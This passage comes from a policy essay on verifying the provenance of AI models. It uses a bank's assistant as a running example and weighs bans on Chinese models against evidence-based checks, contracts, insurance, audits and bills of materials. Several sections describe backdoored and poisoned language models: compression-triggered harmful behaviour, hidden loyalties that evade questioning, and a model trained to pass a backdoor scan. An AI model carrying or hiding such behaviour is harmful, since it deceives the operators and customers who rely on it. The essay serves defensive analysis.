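In March 2026 Australia's cyber security agency released guidance on AI supply chains with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. NCSC New Zealand published its version as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*. The guidance isn't binding. It advises any organisation that develops or uses AI to identify its suppliers and their subcontractors, and to require a bill of materials for the model as well as for ordinary software.

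The guidance lists questions for operators to ask a supplier, such as "How do you ensure your model has not been maliciously modified?" It recommends contracts that give the operator audit rights, restrict how the supplier uses the operator's data, and divide responsibility for security. Suppliers should also have to report weaknesses and incidents as soon as they find them. The operator's staff should keep a register of the model versions they have tested and approved.

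The eight governments say that hashes and signatures can't reveal changes made before publication, and that choosing a reputable source reduces the risk without removing it. They are more optimistic about regular performance tests, which they suggest for catching poisoning, but many of the backdoored models described earlier scored as well as clean ones. They also recommend pruning, compressing or fine-tuning a model to disrupt some malicious changes. That can work, but Egashira and colleagues built models that became harmful only when someone compressed them. An operator that changes a model in any of these ways should test it again afterwards.

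### American purchasing rules and Chinese models

The United States has no general law like the AI Act, but the federal government can set conditions for what it buys. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to favour American-made AI. In December it told agencies buying large language models to obtain documents from the vendor, including an acceptable use policy and a model, system or data card. These documents are vendor statements, much like those in Annex XII. A defence law passed that month ordered the Department of Defense to remove models made by DeepSeek and its owner, High-Flyer, from its systems.

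Some members of Congress want a similar ban across the government. According to MeriTalk, a bill called the No Adversarial AI Act would require federal agencies to get special approval before using AI made by companies tied to the Chinese Communist Party or other foreign adversaries.

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their recommendations include barring these models from federal systems, federal contract work and the riskiest functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow process for exceptions. They also recommend a standard for recording where models come from, an AI bill of materials and systematic evaluation of Chinese models (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

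The chairs compare these models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. American phone companies bought it because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. The House Committee on Homeland Security argues that models could be harder to remove, since people can rename them and build them into other products without disclosing their origin.

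Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) says that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American infrastructure, and that one assistant handles about 80,000 conversations a day. The delivery company DoorDash had made significant use of 25 families of Chinese models. It told the committees that it could replace most of them almost immediately, but that replacing one built into a larger system could take up to six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one, so they may have no contract through which to demand evidence.

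According to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), officials discussed a milder measure that would make companies say on their websites that they use Chinese models, though it was unclear whether the plan would go ahead. Airbnb's customers would then learn the developer's country, which the EU's chatbot rule doesn't require companies to tell them, but not how anyone had changed or tested the model.

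### The case for judging a model by its country

The best argument for a ban based on the developer's country is that nobody can currently rule out hidden behaviour in a large model, so a buyer has to consider who had the chance to put it there. Chinese law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work, and a developer has years of access to its model's data and weights. The developer's country can therefore serve as a proxy for an adversary's access, which the buyer can't observe. Such a ban can still look crude, because it treats a carefully documented Chinese model the same as a careless one.

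Whether this argument works depends on how many hidden behaviours an inspection catches. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2% of models from a rival country have a hidden behaviour, compared with 0.2% of domestic ones. If an inspection catches 10% of hidden behaviours, a foreign model that passes still has a 1.8% chance of having one, about nine times the risk of an uninspected domestic model. If it catches 95%, the chance falls to 0.1%, and the inspected foreign model is the safer choice. The risks are equal when the inspection catches about 90%.

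Real inspections come closer to that figure for some threats than for others. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner found 36 of 41 crude backdoors, or 88%, while the questioning techniques that Lamerton and Roger tried almost never exposed a narrow loyalty. So the developer's country should matter more to a buyer worried about a subtle loyalty planted by a state than to one worried about simple backdoors. This argument depends on the two countries having quite different rates of hidden behaviour, and nobody knows the true rate in either.

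A ban is also quick to apply, and an attacker can't get around it by training a model to pass a particular test, as Khilar did to pass his own scan. It also addresses a risk unrelated to tampering. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that relying on Chinese models gives Beijing leverage and spreads the models' security weaknesses even if nobody there does anything. Scanning the weights can't determine whether future versions will remain available on acceptable terms.

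The weakness of the argument is that a model's country of origin often does not show who had access to its training. An attacker anywhere can plant text on the public web, and an American developer can have a disloyal employee. The rule is also hard to enforce without evidence about the files themselves. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, counts more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face, and a supplier may not know or disclose that it uses one. The House chairs' proposal for a provenance standard is partly meant to address this. Lawmakers would also have to decide how much retraining turns a Chinese model into an American one, which is hard for models like those in Cisco's study of Nemotron.

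Bans on purchases don't affect attackers, either. The chairs cite break-ins at several large South Korean banks in autumn 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The banks would have been just as exposed if they had never used Chinese AI.

### The case for judging a model by the evidence

Rules based on evidence would apply equally to every model, wherever it came from. They might require a signed hash, a record of each conversion, and tests of the exact copy in use. These requirements could expose a dishonest converter in any country. They would also give a foreign developer a reason to document its work, whereas under a ban on foreign models it gains nothing by being more open.

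Tests have found problems that a model's country of origin could only suggest. The House report cites research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. This looks like a trigger, although it could be an accidental effect of training. CNAS says agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on American models. An operator can run tests like these on its own copy of a model, even if someone has renamed it and nobody knows where it came from.

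CNAS, which is wary of Chinese AI, wants the Commerce Department to publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of the release of any advanced Chinese model. It also wants the department to recommend testing practices for cloud companies that host models from untrusted developers. These practices would help the bank more than a list of banned countries if the cloud companies applied them to every model. In 2024 NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, recommended a similar approach to open-weight models in general, with the government collecting evidence of their risks and comparing it with preset thresholds.

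Seventy-two hours is enough to measure how well a model can hack or how often it refuses dangerous requests, but not to find a hidden loyalty. No known amount of time would be enough to rule one out. The House report itself warns that Chinese models may differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". A rule requiring proof that a model has no hidden loyalty would ban every model, including American ones. If regulators accepted the developer's paperwork instead, a state-backed attacker could supply it as easily as anyone else.

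The choice therefore depends on what a hidden behaviour could do. On a military network, one successful trigger might be disastrous, and the government can afford a more expensive model, so excluding a rival country's models is reasonable even without evidence against a particular one. The case is much weaker for an assistant that drafts letters for a bank employee to check. Replacing an open Chinese model with a closed American service could leave the bank with less evidence about the model, because the bank could no longer hash or scan the weights. The bank could satisfy a rule about the developer's country by choosing an American open-weight model. But if it got the 4-bit copy from the same anonymous converter, it still wouldn't know who had last changed the file.

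## What users, business customers and regulators can reasonably demand

The law leaves customers and suppliers to negotiate over most of the evidence about a model. Some of that evidence nobody can produce, and some would cost more than it is worth. A demand for evidence is reasonable if it meets three conditions:

- The evidence exists, or somebody can produce it at a bearable cost.
- The party that receives the demand controls the evidence.
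- The answer could change a decision.

A customer cannot reasonably demand a guarantee that the bank's assistant has no backdoor, because nobody can give one. A request for the developer's training data belongs with the developer rather than the bank. Demanding a 200-page technical report is pointless if the customer would use the assistant whatever the report contained.

Whether a cost is bearable depends on what the evidence might prevent. Let p be the chance that a model has a certain flaw, d the chance that a check would find it, and L the loss if nobody does. The check is then worth up to

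p × d × L.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 3% of converted copies on a hub have a crude flaw, that testing finds 60% of these, and that a flaw would cost the bank £2 million. Testing is worth £36,000, so a £20,000 test is good value. Now suppose that 0.1% of models have a secret loyalty, that questioning the model exposes 1% of these, and that a loyalty would cost the bank £50 million. Questioning is worth only £500, despite the much larger loss, because it would almost certainly miss the problem.

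Customers can also share costs. One bank could not justify spending £2 million on an audit of a developer's training data, but the same audit would cost £2,000 each if 1,000 operators that use the model split the bill. So it often makes sense for a regulator or an auditor to examine the developer once on everybody's behalf.

| Evidence | Who can supply it | What it settles | What it leaves open | Status |
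|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's name, version and hash | Operator | Which file the operator claims to run | Whether the claim is true and the file is sound | Available now |
| Tests of the exact copy | Operator or a testing company | How it behaves on prompts like the tested ones | Triggers nobody tried | Available now |
| Scan of the weights | Anyone with the weights | That a backdoor exists, if the scan finds one | Subtle loyalties; attackers who prepared for the scan | Experimental |
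| Developer's signature | Developer | That these are the files the developer approved | Everything before signing | Available now, for few models |
| Recomputed conversion | Anyone with the original weights and the settings | That the copy is a faithful conversion | Flaws in the original | Available now for some files |
| Signed training record | Developer, fine-tuner or training service | What the signer claims went into the model | Whether the claim is true; poisoned inputs | Possible now, rare for large models |
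| Bill of materials | Every supplier | Which systems to check after news of a flaw | Whether the entries are true and complete | Available now, with no agreed minimum |
| Ancestry test | Anyone with the weights | Whether the model is related to a named one | What anyone changed afterwards | Available now |
| Training data | Developer | What the model learned from, if the data is complete | What effect the data had | Costly, and usually secret |
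| Proof of training | Developer | That certain data and code produced the weights | Whether the data or code was harmful | Experimental for large models |
| Hardware attestation | Host, with keys from the chip maker | Which weights produced an answer | Hidden behaviour; a host that tampers with its own machines | Available now on some chips, at extra cost |

### Members of the public

The bank's customers can't check a signature or interpret a training record, and they shouldn't have to. They need to know which model they are dealing with and who is accountable for it, and the bank can tell them at almost no cost.

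A useful notice would list the model's developer and version, who last changed its files, and when. Few customers would use this information at first, but if researchers announced a flaw in that version, a customer, journalist or consumer group could ask the bank whether its assistant was affected.

The bank might not want to name the exact version, because attackers could then prepare prompts for it in advance. This risk is real but probably small, since attackers can often learn a model's family by asking it. The bank could publish the developer and the model family, and give the exact version and hash to regulators and to customers with a complaint.

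The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) warns that with so many companies involved, it is hard to determine who is responsible for a failure. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* says that an operator bears legal responsibility for its model's output even though it can't see how the model was trained. This is hard on the bank, but it would be harder on customers if they had to pursue a converter they had never heard of. A customer should be able to complain to the bank and have a person review any decision that affected her. The bank can then raise the matter with its suppliers.

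### Business customers

A business customer can write its demands into a contract. ThoughtRiver's *AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts* (2026), a guide from a contract-software company, lists disclosure, audit rights and incident notification among the clauses that are becoming standard. Accuracy warranties and liability for false answers are still in dispute. The bank could reasonably ask its cloud host for:

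- the hash of the file it loads, with hardware attestation if its chips support it;
- notice before it changes the weights, precision, system prompt, software or type of chip;
- prompt warning of any security incident;
- help with questions from the bank's regulators.

Texas Bar Practice's *Contract Considerations for AI Vendors* (2025) has a sample clause for cases where a regulator requires the customer to verify that it complies with the law. Under the clause, the supplier must promptly provide the necessary information and documents. This suits a bank, because its supervisors may ask about things that only the supplier knows.

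The National Law Review suggests a warranty that the AI tool contains no known vulnerabilities or malicious code, and a way to update the contract after major changes to the model. A supplier can honestly give such a warranty for a model with a backdoor that the supplier has never discovered. The warranty still has some value, because a supplier that knew about a problem and hid it would breach the contract.

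Many suppliers will refuse stronger terms. Stanford Law School's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, which uses data from the contract-certification company TermScout, finds that AI vendors often allocate risk in their own favour. According to State of AI's summary of the figures, only 17% of AI vendors warranted that their product would match its documentation, compared with 42% of software vendors generally. The bank may get stronger terms from a cloud host that wants its business than from a large developer with millions of customers.

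The bank has no contract with the stranger who converted its model or with a developer that gave the weights away, so it can't reasonably expect either to accept audits or pay damages. But it can get its model elsewhere, by converting a signed release itself or by paying a company that distributes open-weight models to take responsibility for one.

Small developers can fairly complain that a long list of demands would favour large competitors with legal departments. The demands on each developer should therefore match its resources. Signing a release takes minutes, and a converter can list its settings in a text file, so even a hobbyist can do both. Only large developers can be expected to pay for outside audits and defences against foreign intelligence services. Banerjee and Aarne limit their proposals to the most advanced systems to spare small developers, but this also leaves out the converters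 and fine-tuners who can most easily alter a bank's model. These groups should still have to sign their releases and list their settings.

### Warranties and insurance

A warranty can make somebody pay if a model fails, but it doesn't show that the model is sound. Under Munich Re's aiSure scheme, for example, an AI company guarantees its model's performance to customers, and the insurer backs the guarantee. A company that knows its model is unreliable should find this backing expensive, so offering a guarantee is some evidence of quality. But it is evidence only about failures that customers would notice. A model with a secret loyalty could meet every performance target and never lead to a claim.

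*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using insurers' public statements. Eight products appeared to cover data poisoning. Most AI policies did not specifically address missing provenance, and none covered the combined losses if one developer's model failed many customers at once.

Insurers avoid that last risk because many customers could claim at once. Suppose 1,000 banks each have a 1% chance of losing £1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects ten claims, or £10 million, and would receive more than 20 claims less than once in 500 years. If all the banks use the same model and it fails for everyone or no one, the expected loss is still £10 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance of owing £1 billion. A backdoor in a popular base model would produce simultaneous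 losses like these, so insurance is weakest where an operator has most reason to worry about what happened upstream.

Leung and colleagues measured marketing claims, not contract wording or whether insurers paid out. What insurers choose to cover is also a poor guide to risk. In a companion study of 3,054 incidents, the researchers found no recorded cases of model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes, yet seven products covered it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem.

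Ordinary business policies may not help either. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add a standard exclusion for generative AI to general liability policies, and most policyholders haven't checked whether they are affected, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) argues that government intervention could help a proper market for AI insurance develop. Even then, insurers may not be able to cover every loss. Anthropic warns in its stock-market filing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed their capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

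The bank should ask its insurer in writing whether its policy covers losses from a flawed or doctored model, since only the insurer can answer that. If it doesn't, the bank might buy special cover or keep the assistant away from decisions where a mistake would be expensive.

### Regulators

A regulator can demand training data and internal records that the bank is unlikely to get through any contract. The EU's AI Office already has broad powers to do so. A sensible first request is a list of the data rather than the data itself. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a manifest that gives each source's version, origin, hash, token count and any processing. It also recommends that developers protect the record of how they mixed their sources, such as 80% from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums. With the manifest, a regulator could see how much of the text came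 from a poisoned website.

Regulators can also check how well a developer's defences work. Banerjee and Aarne suggest canary testing, in which the developer plants samples of known malicious data to see whether its filters catch them. As a rule of thumb, a filter that catches 300 out of 300 canaries probably misses fewer than 1% of similar samples. To show that it misses fewer than 0.1%, the developer would need about 3,000 canaries. Either result would be only weak evidence that the filter catches poison unlike the canaries. A regulator could also ask for evidence of who approved each release and whether a second person confirmed that the released weights were the ones tested.

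Developers will object that their data and methods are trade secrets. That is a good reason not to publish them, but it doesn't justify keeping them from everyone. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) points out that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict terms. An inspector could read the most sensitive material on the developer's premises under a non-disclosure agreement. An AI system could also summarise material that no outsider may see, though the inspector would then have to trust the summary. The full report could go to the developer's board and sometimes to regulators, with a redacted version for the public.

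### Independent auditors

Few regulators have the staff to inspect every large developer. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors with confidential access to check developers' safety and security claims. They describe four levels of assurance. The lowest is the best of current practice, which Fortune (2026) compares to the limited-access outside testing that AI companies already commission. At the next level, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

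At the highest level, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the developer. That would greatly help a bank worried that the developer's executives had ordered a secret loyalty, but it wouldn't rule out a backdoor the developer had missed.

The software-security company Semgrep makes a similar case for outside auditors, who would check the data, filtering and training, in *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026). It also says there is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open-source model, with the possible exception of DeepSeek R1. Since confirmed cases are scarce, it seems sensible to begin audits with the developers of the most widely used models.

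Outside auditors may examine closed models first. RUSI (2026), a British security think tank, studied the risks of giving outside evaluators access to advanced models but excluded open-source ones. But an open-weight developer may keep its training data as secret as a closed developer does, so its customers need an auditor too.

The worst outcome would be an audit that reassures people without finding anything out. Developers usually choose and pay their auditors, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues propose public disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want findings to lapse automatically when the facts behind them change, since a report can become misleading within days of an update. These are good safeguards, although several contributors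 work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and would gain business from the plan.

### Bills of materials

Bills of materials would reach many more suppliers than audits could. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a policy memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, sets out two routes to wider use. Friedman previously led the US government's work on bills of materials for software.

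The supply-side approach is to agree on a short list of fields that every bill of materials should contain. A supplier can usually give a model's name, version, hash, licence and immediate source, but will find it much harder to describe the data's original source, country of origin and processing by earlier owners. Friedman and Leiserson would keep these difficult fields and have suppliers mark missing answers as a "known unknown". A bank could then at least see the gap and decide whether it mattered.

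Customers and governments can require suppliers to keep an inventory of their components and answer questions about it. Banks know this approach from the payment card industry's security standard, which requires an inventory of custom software and the third-party components in it. The memo's sample clause extends the requirement to models and datasets, and says the inventory must be good enough for the supplier to assess newly discovered risks quickly. If a backdoor were reported in a base model, the bank could ask each supplier whether any of its products contained that model, and the supplier could answer without revealing anything else.

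Each route has problems on its own. Experts could discuss fields for years if no customer was waiting for the result. But if every customer demands its own kind of bill, suppliers have to fill in dozens of different forms, which is hardest on small ones. If suppliers only have to promise that they keep an inventory, some won't keep one. The threat of a lawsuit for false claims helps only if the requirement is clear. Friedman and Leiserson therefore want to pursue both routes on a fixed timetable. Their sample law gives officials 540 days to decide what a bill must contain and another 180 to require bills in government contracts, about two years in total.

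This seems the most practical reform for an ordinary operator, although it would help the bank react to a flaw but not discover one.

### Stronger defences at the developers

Banerjee and Aarne make four recommendations to the US government, aimed mainly at stopping attacks before a model leaves its developer.

Banerjee and Aarne would start with mock attacks. Intelligence agencies would try to break into developers' systems, while private security companies tried to poison models on isolated test equipment. One or two developers would volunteer at first, and by the third year the exercises could be compulsory for those with large federal contracts. The precedent is a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team, using only publicly available tools, exposed serious weaknesses in American military networks and infrastructure. The results of the new exercises would be classified,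 so the bank would benefit from better defences but couldn't use the results to compare developers. Banerjee and Aarne admit they don't know how to stage a realistic attack on pretraining data, because the poison has to survive all the later training.

Their proposed security standards would be more useful to customers. NIST, the US standards agency, would define three voluntary levels of protection:

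| Level | Attackers it should stop | Attackers' resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Criminal groups and insiders | About 10 people, up to $1 million |
| 2 | Many foreign intelligence agencies | About 100 people for a year, up to $10 million |
| 3 | The most capable states' top-priority operations | About 1,000 people over several years, up to about $1 billion |

A bank could ask which level its developer met and put the answer in a contract. Nobody can offer the third level yet, because the necessary technology isn't ready.

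Banerjee and Aarne also want a centre where developers, cloud companies and security agencies can warn one another about attacks, with legal protection so that sharing doesn't break competition law. Their list of members leaves out model hubs and operators. The centre could pass warnings to the bank through the financial industry's information-sharing body, which Banerjee and Aarne cite as a template.

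Finally, they want government research agencies to hire three programme managers to work on detecting compromised models, securing developers' infrastructure and safely using models that nobody fully trusts. This would take the longest of the four to help the bank, but it is the only one aimed directly at turning experimental evidence into something operators can use.

### The bank's evidence file

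The bank doesn't have to wait for these reforms. Suppose it drops the anonymous converter's copy, downloads a signed release from the developer and makes its own 4-bit version. It could then put together this file:

| Item | What it supports | Whom the reader still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's signature and matching hashes | The bank started from the developer's release | The developer, for everything before signing |
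| Conversion settings, software version and hash of the 4-bit file | The copy is a faithful conversion | Nobody, if an outsider can recompute it |
| Test results for that file on the host's chips, with the real chat template | The assistant behaved acceptably on the tested prompts | The bank or its testing company |
| Report from a backdoor scan | The scan found none of the backdoors it can detect | The scanning company |
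| Host's hardware attestation, or its own record of the loaded hash | The host ran the tested file | The host, and the chip maker if there is attestation |
| Developer's model card and summary of training data | What the developer says about its training | The developer |
| Supplier contracts and the insurer's written answer | Who must report changes and who pays for which losses | The companies that signed them |
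| Logs of prompts, answers and model versions | Which answers to review if a flaw comes to light | The bank |

The bank still can't obtain:

- the full training data, or proof that the developer's summary is complete;
- assurance that no insider or outsider poisoned the model before the developer signed it;
- a test that rules out every backdoor or secret loyalty;
- certainty that a host with physical access to the machines hasn't faked its attestation.

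A thick file can make people overconfident, so the bank should put this second list on the first page. It should also note what would make each item out of date. A new chip or system prompt, for example, would mean repeating the tests. The bank has to manage the remaining risk by limiting what the assistant can do and monitoring what it does.

The file would also help the bank if a customer sued. According to Risk & Insurance, operators are not generally liable without fault, but they can be liable for failing to take reasonable care or for making misleading claims. A good file is evidence of care, but a boastful summary of it could mislead customers, so whatever the bank tells them should remain true even if a researcher finds a backdoor the next day.

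| A statement the bank could truthfully sign | An overclaiming statement |
|---|---|
| "Our assistant uses version 2.1 of Developer X's model. We checked the developer's signature, made the compressed copy ourselves and tested it on our cloud host's machines. We found no sign of tampering, but no test can rule out hidden behaviour, and we have not seen the training data. Our staff check every letter before we send it. We will announce any change of model, and we are responsible for the assistant's mistakes." | "Our assistant uses a secure, fully verified model. Rigorous testing proves that it has no backdoors, bias or hidden loyalties. Its signed supply chain guarantees that nobody has tampered with it, so you can rely on its answers." |
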